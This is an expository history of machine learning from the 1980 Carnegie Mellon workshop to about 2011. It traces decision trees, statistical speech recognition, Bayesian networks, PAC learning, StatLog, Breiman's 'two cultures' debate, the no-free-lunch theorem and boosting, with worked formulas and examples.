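In 1980 Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell held a workshop on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Tom Dietterich, who attended as a student, remembers about thirty people and "probably thirty completely different talks" (interview played in Mitchell's 2026 lecture, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*). Mostow reported after the second workshop that some of the papers had gone into a book (1983, *1983 International Machine Learning Workshop*). The three organisers explained the new interest in learning as an attempt to get past the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in building AI systems (Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell 1983, *Machine Learning*).

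In his chapter of the book, Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first symbolic AI programs in the 1950s, asked why machines should learn at all. People learn slowly and pass on their expertise with great effort, whereas anyone can copy a program, so he suggested it might be better to program the knowledge in directly. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, replied that copying only spreads knowledge that some machine already has. A chess grandmaster cannot write down a procedure for finding good moves, so a machine may have to find one through experience. Simon had allowed for another exception, systems too complex for anyone to modify by hand.

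Simon defined learning as any change that lets a system do better the second time, on the same task or on another "drawn from the same population". The last phrase is statistical language, but Simon did not build a theory of sampling on it. Scott thought the definition too broad, because a new razor blade improves shaving without any learning, and also too narrow, because people learn many facts they never use. Scott found a harder case in Samuel's checkers program, which did worse against strong players after practicing against weak ones, although it was clearly learning to beat the weak ones. A statistician would ask which population of opponents the program was meant to play.

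The journal followed in 1986. Langley remarked that the name "machine learning" had the same benefits and problems as "artificial intelligence", and that both names would last. He described the field's central tendency rather than defining it strictly. He wrote that the field shared AI's preference for symbols over numbers and for heuristic search over algorithms with guarantees, though it excluded neither alternative, and that it was much closer to AI and cognitive science than to pattern recognition. He expected most papers to describe a running program that improved over time. He also included programs that rediscovered scientific laws or reasoned by analogy because they raised many of the same issues, even though they often involved no learning in the narrow sense. A later editorial, *Human and Machine Learning* (1986), called AI the "parent field".

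### What counted as learning

Much of the early research aimed to produce logical descriptions. Patrick Winston, a student of Minsky's, had written a program in 1970 that learned what an arch is from line drawings of arches and of structures that were almost arches. It produced descriptions such as two blocks that do not touch and together support a third. Bruce Buchanan's group at Stanford wrote a program that learned rules for how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. It learned the rules for one class of steroids from fewer than a dozen spectra, and a chemistry journal published them.

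Mitchell's doctoral thesis introduced version spaces, in which a learning program keeps every hypothesis that fits all the examples so far and discards the others. The program can stop when only one hypothesis is left, and until then it can request the example that would rule out the most candidates. A statistician would spot at once that if the teacher mislabels a single example, the program permanently discards the correct hypothesis.

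Other programs needed only one example and did not estimate anything from a sample. In explanation-based learning, which Mitchell and two colleagues surveyed in the journal's first issue, the program already has a theory of its subject. Given a red cup that belongs to Edgar, the program proves from the theory that the object is a cup because it is light, has a handle, stands on a flat base and is open at the top. It keeps the properties used in the proof and drops the colour and the owner. Researchers used similar methods to teach programs to plan and solve problems. After solving a problem through a long search, a program could work out why the successful steps had worked and try them earlier next time.

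Dietterich told Mitchell that machine learning then "was not a field of statistics." He said researchers believed each learning problem had a right answer, which was a particular logical expression. If a program found a different expression that fitted the data equally well, they thought it had failed. They also had no settled idea of a separate test set.

Neural network research revived in 1986, the year of the journal's first issue, though mostly outside the journal. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that year that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, which researchers in the 1960s had failed to do. The method calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Hinton, who points out that several groups had invented the method earlier, demonstrated it on two family trees.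 From 104 facts of the form "person, relation, person", the network learned to predict the third term from the first two, and Hinton then tested it on eight facts he had held back.

### Two kinds of decision tree

Decision trees came closest to being a shared subject. A tree classifies a case by testing one variable at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a final label. AI researchers and statisticians both learned to build these trees from data using nearly the same procedure.

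Ross Quinlan's version of decision trees began in psychology, where his doctoral supervisor, Earl Hunt, had used them to model how people learn concepts. About fifteen years later, on sabbatical at Stanford, Quinlan sat in on a course given by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, who challenged the class to predict the outcome of a chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight, from features of the position. Quinlan wrote a program called ID3, which grew a tree from a random subset of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the tree got any wrong, the program added some of those positions to the subset and started again, until the tree made no errors. Quinlan reported that a few rounds were enough for up to 30,000 cases with 50 variables. Companies soon sold descendants of the program, and Westinghouse credited one of them with more than ten million dollars a year in extra revenue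 from nuclear fuel.

On the statistical side, the social scientists James Morgan and John Sonquist had published a tree method called AID in 1963. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) reports that statisticians took little interest at first, and that several who examined it objected that it could badly overfit and did not account for how the tree would change with a different sample.

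The people who revived the idea were not conventional statisticians either. Jerome Friedman was a physicist who ran a computing research group at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. In *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (2015), he describes looking for a fast way to find nearest neighbours. He and two computer science students had divided the data into boxes by repeatedly splitting the most spread-out variable at its median. He realised that to classify, he should instead split on the variable that best separated the classes. Meanwhile Leo Breiman, a probabilist who had resigned his professorship to become a consultant, was working on trees in industry with Charles Stone. In *Remembering Leo* (2010), Friedman recalls that Breiman proposed writing a book because "No statistics journal would ever publish this." The book, *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), by Breiman, Friedman,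 Richard Olshen and Stone, gave the method its name, CART.

ID3 and CART chose their questions by different formulas. Let p be the proportion of cases in a group that belong to the first of two classes. Quinlan measured how mixed the group was by its entropy, the average information, in bits, needed to say which class a case belongs to. CART's usual measure was the Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different classes:

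$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad G(p)=1-p^2-(1-p)^2.$$

Suppose a question splits ten cases, five from each class, into two groups. One group has four cases from the first class and one from the second, and the other has the reverse. The entropy is 1 bit before the split and −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits in each group afterwards, so the information gain is about 0.28 bits. The Gini impurity falls from 0.5 to 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32 in each group, a drop of 0.18.

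A second question might produce one group split three to none and another split two to five. If each group takes the label of its majority, both questions leave two cases wrong, and the 1972 method THAID, which counted only majorities, would have rated them equal. The second question scores higher on both entropy (0.40 to 0.28) and Gini (0.21 to 0.18), because three of the cases are already in a group of their own and only the other group still needs sorting.

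The choice of formula therefore did little to make one method AI and the other statistics. The main technical difference was how they set the size of the tree. ID3 kept splitting until it had classified every training case correctly, which suited chess, where the data contain no noise because each position has a definite value. CART grew a tree that was too large and then cut it back to the size with the lowest error under cross-validation, which tests trees on cases left out of the data used to grow them. *Classification and Regression Trees* also proved conditions under which trees approach the lowest possible error as the data grow. The difference between the methods was shrinking by 1986, when Quinlan's paper dealt with noisy data, used the chi-squared test to decide whether a split was worth making, and cited bounds on expected error that favoured simpler trees.

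de Ville, in *Decision trees*, traces both traditions to models of biological and cognitive processes. That fits Quinlan, who learned about trees from a psychologist, better than Friedman, who came to them from a search problem in physics. The aims did differ. Quinlan wanted to build expert systems without the interviews, and the CART authors wanted to predict and to know how far to trust the prediction. A hospital with a tree that diagnosed patients could not have told from the tree which aim had produced it.

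### Speech recognition at IBM

Mitchell finds it remarkable that machine learning went through most of the 1980s "without even noticing that statistics exist". That is roughly true of the workshops but much less true of AI as a whole, where speech research had adopted statistical methods a decade earlier.

From 1971 to 1976 ARPA funded a project to make computers understand spoken sentences. Most of the systems combined hand-written knowledge about sounds, words and grammar. In the final tests Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, in which separate modules posted guesses for one another to confirm or reject, understood 74% of sentences, or 91% with a more restrictive grammar. A system from the company BBN understood 44%. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy scored highest, at 95%. It compiled its knowledge into one large network and searched for the best path through it. This design came partly from an earlier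 program by James Baker that treated speech as a random process. Harpy had an easier task than BBN's system, though, because its grammar allowed far fewer words at each point.

At IBM, Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, led a group that made the random process the whole method. Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the sequence that is most probable given the sound, and by Bayes' rule that is

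$$\hat W=\arg\max_W P(W\mid A)=\arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W).$$

The probability of the sound can be ignored because it is the same for every W. The acoustic model, P(A|W), gives the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The language model, P(W), gives the probability that anyone would say them. If a sound fits "wreck a nice beach" three times as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" a thousand times as often, the recogniser scores "recognise speech" about 333 times higher.

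Jelinek's group estimated both models from recordings and text. Their language model predicted each word from the two before it, which raised a familiar statistical problem. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences. After training on 1.5 million words of patents about lasers, the group found that 23% of the three-word sequences in new text from the same source had never occurred in training. A plain count would have given them a probability of zero. The group therefore mixed three observed frequencies,

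$$P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)=\lambda_3 f(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)+\lambda_2 f(w_3\mid w_2)+\lambda_1 f(w_3),$$

and chose the weights λ, which add up to 1, by testing on text they had held back. Like Stein's estimator, the mixture pulls an unreliable figure towards a steadier one.

In 1983 Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Robert Mercer reported that IBM's recogniser got fewer than 1% of sentences wrong on the artificial language used in Harpy's ARPA test. On the patents, a much harder task, it got about 9% of words wrong. IBM had recorded a single speaker in quiet conditions, so the first figure does not show by itself that statistics beat rules. The rule-based side's later move to statistical methods is better evidence. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Raj Reddy, whose group had built Hearsay-II, completed Sphinx, a recogniser based on the same statistical principles as IBM's. With a 997-word vocabulary and a grammar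 that narrowed the choices, it recognised about 96% of words from speakers it had not been trained on.

Leonard Baum and colleagues had published the standard algorithm for fitting such models in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1970. IBM's 1983 paper appeared in an engineering journal for pattern analysis and machine intelligence, and it addressed a task that ARPA had funded as AI. An AI researcher could still object that ARPA had wanted machines to understand speech, while IBM's only transcribed it.

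### The quarrel over probability

The dispute over probability in expert systems concerned reasoning more than learning. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had argued in 1969 that a program could not rely on numerical probabilities because the information needed to assign them was not usually available. The joint probabilities of just 20 yes-or-no facts require more than a million numbers. Builders of expert systems therefore invented substitutes. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections, attached a "certainty factor" to each conclusion. It combined the factors a and b from two pieces of favourable evidence into a + b(1 − a), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. If both pieces came from the same laboratory test, the program counted that test twice.

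*In Defense of Probability*, Peter Cheeseman's paper at the main international AI conference in 1985, attacked the substitutes for probability. Cheeseman argued that a program needed only probability to reason under uncertainty, and that critics had mistaken probability for a frequency. If a probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports a belief, a program can have one for a case nobody has counted. This answered the objection that probabilities require counts, but a program could still need a million numbers.

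Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, dealt with those. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. The program stores only the probability of each variable given its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it, and multiplies:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i).$$

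If each of 20 yes-or-no variables has at most three parents, 160 numbers are enough. Mitchell gives an example with smoking, lung cancer and X-rays. Suppose that 1% of smokers and 0.1% of other people have lung cancer, and that an X-ray looks abnormal in 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. An abnormal X-ray then raises the probability of lung cancer to about 15% for a smoker and to less than 2% for a non-smoker. The network needs no separate rule for either case.

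If a doctor supplies all the probabilities, a Bayesian network involves no data or estimation. Pearl's networks therefore brought probability into AI before they brought in much statistics. More statistics came in when researchers began to learn the probabilities, and then the arrows, from records. Mitchell regards this work as the main theme of machine learning in the 1990s.

Statisticians also took up AI. In 1985 William Gale of Bell Laboratories organised the first workshop on AI and statistics, where one subject was what AI could do for statisticians. Gale and Daryl Pregibon had built an expert system called REX that guided its user through a regression and warned when the data violated the assumptions. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an efficient way to calculate with networks like Pearl's, in a *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*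 paper with "expert systems" in its title.

### How many examples are enough

In the early 1980s, machine learning had many programs but almost no theory of how much data they needed. Leslie Valiant, who studied the complexity of computation, supplied one in 1984. In his model, later called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner receives random examples from a fixed but unknown source. Whatever the source, the learner must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule whose error on new cases from that source is at most ε. Its running time must also grow no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

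Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list of rules, H, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all m examples. Call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is no more than |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

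$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

One example is the set of rules such as "x₁ and not x₄", which join some of ten yes-or-no variables with "and". Each variable can appear as it is, negated, or not at all, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 examples. With twenty variables, there are over a million possible inputs, but the bound is only about 250 examples.

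The result also applies to Mitchell's version spaces. After 140 examples, with 95% confidence, every hypothesis left in the space has an error of at most 10%, so it hardly matters whether the program has found the "right" one. This guarantee fails if some labels are wrong or no rule on the list is correct. A similar argument then gives a weaker guarantee, that each rule's error on the examples is within ten percentage points of its true error. For the ten variables, about 730 examples are enough.

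Valiant told Mitchell that people were persuaded by a result about more complicated formulas. These formulas join any number of clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for determining whether such a formula can ever be true, yet a program can learn such a formula quickly from examples. The program starts with every possible clause and deletes those that a positive example violates. With ten variables there are 1,160 possible clauses, so there are at most 2¹¹⁶⁰ formulas, and the bound comes to about 8,100 examples.

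The argument fails for a perceptron, which has infinitely many possible weights. Two Soviet researchers, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, had already solved that problem. They replaced the number of rules with the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. For straight lines in a plane, the VC dimension is 3. Lines can split three points that are not in a row into any two groups, but no set of four points can be split in every way. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair, which is the exclusive-or problem again.

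In 1989 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth combined the two theories. They showed that learning from any source is possible if and only if the VC dimension is finite. For lines in a plane, their formula guarantees at most 10% error with 95% confidence from about 1,700 examples. That is far more than needed in practice, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible source.

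Mitchell credits Valiant with the framing that made this kind of theory possible, in particular the assumption that training and test cases come from the same source. But Cover and Hart had made that assumption in 1967, and so had Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who were working on pattern recognition when they published their main theorem in a probability journal in 1971. Valiant added the limit on computing time. A machine that has to learn needs both the bound of 140 examples, which a statistician could fairly claim, and the fast procedure for finding the rule, which came from computer science.

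### StatLog runs the methods on the same data

By 1990 three groups of researchers were classifying cases from examples, and each mostly compared its methods with its own earlier ones. The European Community funded a project called StatLog to compare the three groups' methods with each other. Michie, whose chess problem had led to ID3, edited the results with the statisticians Spiegelhalter and Charles Taylor as *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (1994). The project ran more than twenty methods on about twenty data sets, from satellite images to credit records, and measured error on cases not used in training. These are the error rates of four methods on three of the larger sets; C4.5 is Quinlan's successor to ID3.

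| Method | Satellite images | Printed letters | Space shuttle readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 17.1% | 30.2% | 4.83% |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.4% | 6.8% | 0.44% |
| Neural network (backpropagation) | 13.9% | 32.7% | 0.43% |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 15.0% | 13.2% | 0.10% |

No group performed best overall. Ross King, Cao Feng and Alistair Sutherland analysed twelve of the data sets in 1995 and concluded that the best method depended critically on the data. Trees and rules tended to do well where variables had extreme values or were mostly categories. This is partly because a tree only tests whether a value lies above or below a threshold, so an enormous value affects it no more than a moderately large one, whereas it can badly distort a linear discriminant.

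The choice of loss also affected the results. For 1,000 German loan applicants, the project counted accepting a bad risk as five times as costly as refusing a good one. Refusing everybody would have cost an average of 0.70 per applicant. The linear discriminant had an average cost of about 0.54, while C4.5, which did not account for the unequal costs, averaged about 0.99.

StatLog's labels show how unsettled the boundary was. King and his colleagues listed CART, whose four authors mostly held posts in statistics, under symbolic learning. The StatLog book justified such a grouping on the grounds that machine learning aims at rules simple enough for people to understand, while statistical methods start from an explicit probability model. Classifying methods by what they produce has some merit, since a doctor can follow a small tree, but it did not separate the two fields for long. Loh describes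 a comparison of 33 methods in 2000 in which trees from C4.5, a machine learning method, had on average about twice as many end points as those from QUEST, which Loh and another statistician had designed.

The contest was possible only because all three groups measured success by error on new cases, which few at the 1980 workshop would have done. Langley (1997) records in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that in 1986 most members of the field recognised mainly methods that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later they accepted any method that improved with experience, including neural networks and probabilistic models. Langley had welcomed the broader range of methods but regretted that the range of tasks had narrowed.

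## 1996 to 2011: complaints from AI researchers and from statisticians

In 1997 Langley, the founding editor of *Machine Learning*, gave the American Association for Artificial Intelligence an invited talk on the narrowing of tasks. He said that machine learning had lost contact with AI, and he wanted it to return to AI's problems. In 2001 Leo Breiman, a co-author of CART, complained that statisticians had shut out much the same research, and he wanted them to adopt machine learning's methods.

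### Langley's argument from the complete agent

Langley took AI's goal to be a complete agent that perceives its surroundings, makes and carries out plans, and communicates with other agents. Learning is central to any such agent. But AI had split into separate communities for fields such as vision, planning and language, and each had moved towards problems that had little to do with building the agent. In the early 1980s machine learning researchers had done considerable work on language, planning and perception. By 1997, Langley argued, most of them studied either classification or simple reactive behaviour, where a program picks its next action from the current situation without planning. Their work therefore had little connection to AI's wider goals.

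Langley acknowledged that research on learning in language and vision was growing, but it was being done by specialists in those areas, who were simplifying their problems to fit the same methods. Language researchers trained classifiers to pick the sense of a word from its neighbours, or to decide where to attach a relative clause. Most vision researchers who used learning treated recognition as a single classification rather than a process that works up from edges to surfaces to objects.

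Langley gave some reasons for the change. The University of California, Irvine, kept a public collection of data sets that made classification experiments very easy to run. Companies interested in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, rewarded the same kind of work. In reinforcement learning, many researchers liked the mathematical elegance of temporal-difference methods, which, like Samuel's checkers program, correct an early estimate with a later one. None of these reasons is evidence that better classifiers lead to an intelligent agent.

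Langley gave counterexamples of the kind of research he wanted. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney's program CHILL learned to parse sentences. It started with rules so general that they accepted many ungrammatical sentences, used correctly parsed examples to find when each rule had been applied rightly or wrongly, and then learned narrower versions of the rules. John Grefenstette's SAMUEL learned whole strategies for tasks such as evading a heat-seeking missile or crossing a minefield, and judged each strategy by the behaviour it produced from start to finish. Langley also named problems that almost nobody was working on, including scheduling and learning from a single puzzling observation, as astronomers did when they explained the first pulsar.

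CHILL also shows a weakness in the argument. The program was trained on right and wrong uses of a rule as positive and negative cases, so it depended on classification too. Langley saw it as AI because of the parser built around the classifier. On that view, someone who improves a classifier may be helping to build an agent without knowing it, and it is hard to tell from the research alone. CHILL's results were also only comparable to those of statistical parsers, so statistical researchers had little reason to switch.

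Langley held to his standard and excluded most of the new recommendation systems on the web because they only made simple predictions. His proposed remedies were broader graduate training and subfields organised around whole systems, such as mobile robots. He also considered favouring ambitious but preliminary papers over quick results on simple tasks, though he expected this to be difficult because many reviewers were recent PhDs "trained to believe in their narrow paradigm".

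Langley was partly responsible for this situation. A biographical note, *Pat Langley*, calls him an early champion of experimental studies of machine learning, and with shared data sets the easiest experiment to publish was a table of error rates. In 2000 he urged authors to go beyond such "bake-offs". *The changing science of machine learning* (Langley, 2011), an editorial for the journal's twenty-fifth year, returned to the complaint. It contrasted the early field, which had studied learning as a part of reasoning, problem solving and language, with one that now concentrated on classification, regression and statistical methods. The next year he founded another journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*. By the community test, the research he criticised was now the core of machine learning, whatever its connection to complete agents. Language models later reopened the question of that connection.

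### Breiman's two cultures

Jerome Friedman had warned statisticians before Breiman did. In a 1997 paper, which *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* quotes at length, he listed fields that had early roots in statistics but that statisticians later ignored, including pattern recognition, neural networks and machine learning. He argued that many of these fields would not have needed to exist if statisticians had treated computing as a basic tool from the start.

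Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outcomes y. In what he called the data modelling culture, a statistician assumes a form for the box's contents, such as a linear regression with normal noise, estimates its parameters and checks the fit. In the algorithmic culture, a researcher treats the contents as unknown, looks for any function that predicts y from x, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture. When he described decision trees to a prominent colleague in the 1970s, the colleague first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

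Leo Breiman's main objection to statisticians' reliance on data models was that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model, and the usual checks rarely show whether it resembles nature. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Many models can also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression. Many of the resulting models will usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, and each implies that different variables matter.

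Breiman's alternative was the random forest. It grows each tree on a random resample of the data, and makes the trees differ more by considering only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. On StatLog's printed letters, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of cases and a forest misclassified 3.4%, half the rate of nearest neighbours. Forests ranked first on all four StatLog data sets that Breiman tried.

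He also wanted to show that a doctor could learn something from a random forest. To measure a variable's importance, he shuffled its values among cases that a tree had not seen and recorded how much the error rose. He tried this on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 measurements on each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and a forest 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 looked most important in the regression, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting no deaths. In the forest, the most important were variables 12 and 17, which were highly correlated, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Even logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19.

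This is good evidence that the regression had misled its users about what mattered. It is weaker evidence for forests in general, because the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients, and Breiman chose the example.

### What Cox and Efron replied

David Cox, who had devised the standard regression model for survival times, called Breiman's picture of statistics a caricature, but one with enough truth to be useful. He accepted that a black box may be best when new cases resemble the old ones, as in forecasting floods a few hours ahead. But people often want predictions for conditions that the data do not cover, such as how many fewer people would get cancer if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Nobody can work that out from a function fitted to past patients without some understanding of how X-rays cause cancer. Cox also preferred to start from a scientific question rather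 than from data.

Breiman agreed about the X-rays and said he had never worked on a project without an objective. But he disagreed with Cox about what most users of statistics do. Cox described careful model-building by experts, while Breiman meant the far larger number of people who run standard software packages and report whatever comes out. Both descriptions could be accurate, in which case the complaint applies more to ordinary practice than to the discipline's principles.

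In his reply, Bradley Efron placed the new methods within statistical theory. He argued that an algorithm with more adjustable parameters than data points can succeed only through some form of biased estimation, such as penalising large coefficients or pruning a tree. Statisticians had managed to analyse only a few cases of biased estimation, including Stein's estimator, so Efron read Breiman's paper as a call for more theory. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to choose favourable examples or to put less effort into tuning the old method. Discussing the hepatitis data, he asked what it means to call a variable "important", and Breiman admitted that the idea still lacked a satisfactory theoretical definition.

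A third discussant, Bruce Hoadley, worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. Since the 1960s, its engineers had been dividing customers into segments, in effect the leaves of a small decision tree, to predict who would fall behind on payments. So the algorithmic culture was already decades old and profitable, but it had developed mostly outside statistics departments.

Later readers have mostly kept to these positions. In *The Two Cultures*, the statistician Robert Kass objects that Breiman made prediction primary and explanation secondary, and so mistook one component of science for the whole. Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalls thinking that Breiman was distinguishing models that describe data from causal models of how the data arise. At least some younger statisticians accepted Breiman's ideas. *Statistical Modeling: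 Returning to its roots* is by a former Stanford student who found most of them "very natural" on first reading, because the department's courses had already taught them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

When learning methods are judged by their accuracy on new cases, none is best in general without assumptions about the problem. David Wolpert proved this in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), and results of this kind became known as no-free-lunch theorems.

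Take three yes-or-no variables, which allow eight possible inputs. A learner has seen the labels of five: 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0, and 100 has the label 1. It must predict the labels of 101, 110 and 111. Learner A decides that the label simply copies the first variable, and predicts 1 for all three. Learner B treats 100 as an exception and predicts 0 for all three. There are eight ways to complete the labelling:

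| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total, out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both learners are wrong half the time, as any other learner would be. Each unseen input has the label 1 in four of the eight completions and 0 in the other four, so any prediction about it is wrong in four of them.

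That argument does not use the five known labels. Counting all completions equally assumes that a fair coin decides every unseen label, so the known labels give no information about the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, therefore describe the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible. The tie disappears under a different assumption. If the label depends on only one variable, only the first row is possible, and A makes no mistakes. If the rule can be any combination of variables or their negations joined by "and", four completions remain (111, 100, 010 and 000). B does slightly better across these four, with 5 errors in 12 predictions against A's 7.

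In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that he ever recommended the uniform average, which he regards as a tool for comparing algorithms. He gives more weight to a puzzle about cross-validation. One scientist picks the method with the lowest error on held-out data, and another picks the one with the highest. Over all possible problems, each beats the other equally often. Nearly everyone would still side with the first scientist, so they must be assuming something about the world, but Wolpert notes that nobody has managed to write down what that assumption is.

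Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard methods take both data and a model chosen by the user, and that learning theory justifies such a method relative to the model. Under Valiant's kind of bound, for example, 140 examples are enough for "and" rules on ten variables, but the number rises to about 7,100 if the list of candidate rules contains every possible function of those variables. Only 1,024 different inputs exist, so the guarantee is then useless, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to expect.

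The theorem matters to someone building an intelligent machine because it rules out a program that learns well in every conceivable world from data alone. It leaves open the possibility of a program that learns as well as people do in this world, since people are subject to the same theorem and still learn. But such a program would need a source of useful assumptions. Langley made a related point in 1997, when he wrote that knowledge helps learning but that a system must first acquire that knowledge. Judged by its aim, the theorem therefore has a fair claim to be AI research, even though its proof requires only counting.

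### Boosting, from learning theory to regression

Boosting began with a question that Michael Kearns and Valiant asked about Valiant's model in the late 1980s: can a method that does only slightly better than guessing always be turned into one with an error as low as you like? Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and he and Yoav Freund later developed a practical version, AdaBoost. It trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the cases that classifier got wrong, trains another on the reweighted data, and repeats. The final answer is a weighted vote of the classifiers.

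In *Additive Logistic Regression* (2000), Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, all at Stanford, derived the same procedure from statistics. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let each simple classifier f also answer +1 or −1. The combined score is an additive model, meaning a sum of simple functions:

$$F(x)=c_1f_1(x)+c_2f_2(x)+\dots$$

The sign of F gives the prediction. The loss for each case is exp(−yF(x)), which is small when F has the right sign and a large size, and grows very fast when F is confidently wrong. Stagewise fitting means adding one term at a time without revising the earlier ones. With F fixed, the next f and c should minimise

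$$\sum_i \exp\!\big(-y_i[F(x_i)+c f(x_i)]\big)=\sum_i w_i\exp\!\big(-c\,y_i f(x_i)\big),\qquad w_i=\exp\!\big(-y_iF(x_i)\big).$$

AdaBoost's case weights have appeared without anyone putting them in. Rescale them to add up to 1, and let e be the total weight of the cases that f gets wrong. For those cases yf(x) is −1, and for the rest it is +1, so the sum is

$$(1-e)\exp(-c)+e\exp(c).$$

For any positive c this is smallest when e is smallest, so the best f is the one with the lowest weighted error. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives exp(2c) = (1−e)/e, and therefore

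$$c=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-e}{e},$$

which is AdaBoost's voting weight.

Suppose there are ten cases of equal weight and the first classifier gets three wrong. Then e is 0.3 and c is about 0.42. After rescaling, the weight of each wrong case rises from 0.1 to 0.167, and that of each right case falls to 0.071. The three wrong cases now carry half the total weight, so the first classifier would do no better than chance under the new weights, and the next classifier has to differ from the first.

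The derivation left the algorithm as it was but gave the score a meaning. With unlimited data, the F that minimises the expected loss is half the logarithm of the odds that y is +1, so

$$P(y=+1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2F(x))}.$$

A score of 0.42 corresponds to a probability of 0.7, which matches a classifier that is right seven times in ten. Once the loss was explicit, researchers could also change it. When F has the wrong sign and a magnitude of 3, the exponential loss is about 20, so a single mislabelled case can dominate the fit. The logistic regression loss is about 6, and the three statisticians used it to build LogitBoost, a variant of boosting. Friedman then extended the idea to other losses as gradient boosting, which became one of the most widely used methods for tabular data.

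In his reply to Breiman, Efron praised the analysis as an example of what statisticians do best, which is to clarify the basis of a new method. Breiman was less satisfied, and wrote in the same exchange that no theory for finite samples explained why boosting worked so well. AdaBoost often kept improving on new cases long after it had fitted every training case, and minimising a loss on the training cases does not explain this. Schapire, Freund and two colleagues had offered an explanation from learning theory in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1998, proposing that later rounds make the vote more decisive.

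The statisticians David Mease and Abraham Wyner attacked the account in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (2008). The Stanford analysis suggested that one-split trees should be enough when each variable contributes separately to the log odds. Mease and Wyner simulated that situation and found that larger trees predicted better. They also found that AdaBoost could classify well even when the probabilities derived from its scores were poor. The derivation of the weights is still valid, but it explains what AdaBoost minimises better than why the result generalises.

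Research on boosting is hard to classify by its method. The same line of algebra can be described as an answer to a question about learning machines or as a step in fitting a regression, and both descriptions led to new results.

### Chomsky, Norvig and the new success stories

In May 2011 the linguist Noam Chomsky answered a question about statistical models of language at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium on minds and machines. He conceded that the models had some successes, but said that their users had adopted a notion of success new to science, which he described as "approximating unanalyzed data". Chomsky thought that a science of language should explain why people can form the sentences they do, and that a model could match a body of text without explaining anything.

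Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied to Chomsky in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. The title refers to Breiman, and Norvig thought Chomsky was really objecting to the algorithmic culture. He pointed out that all the major search engines and speech recognisers relied on trained probabilistic models. He conceded that engineering success is not the aim of science, but argued that it is some evidence that a model has captured something true.

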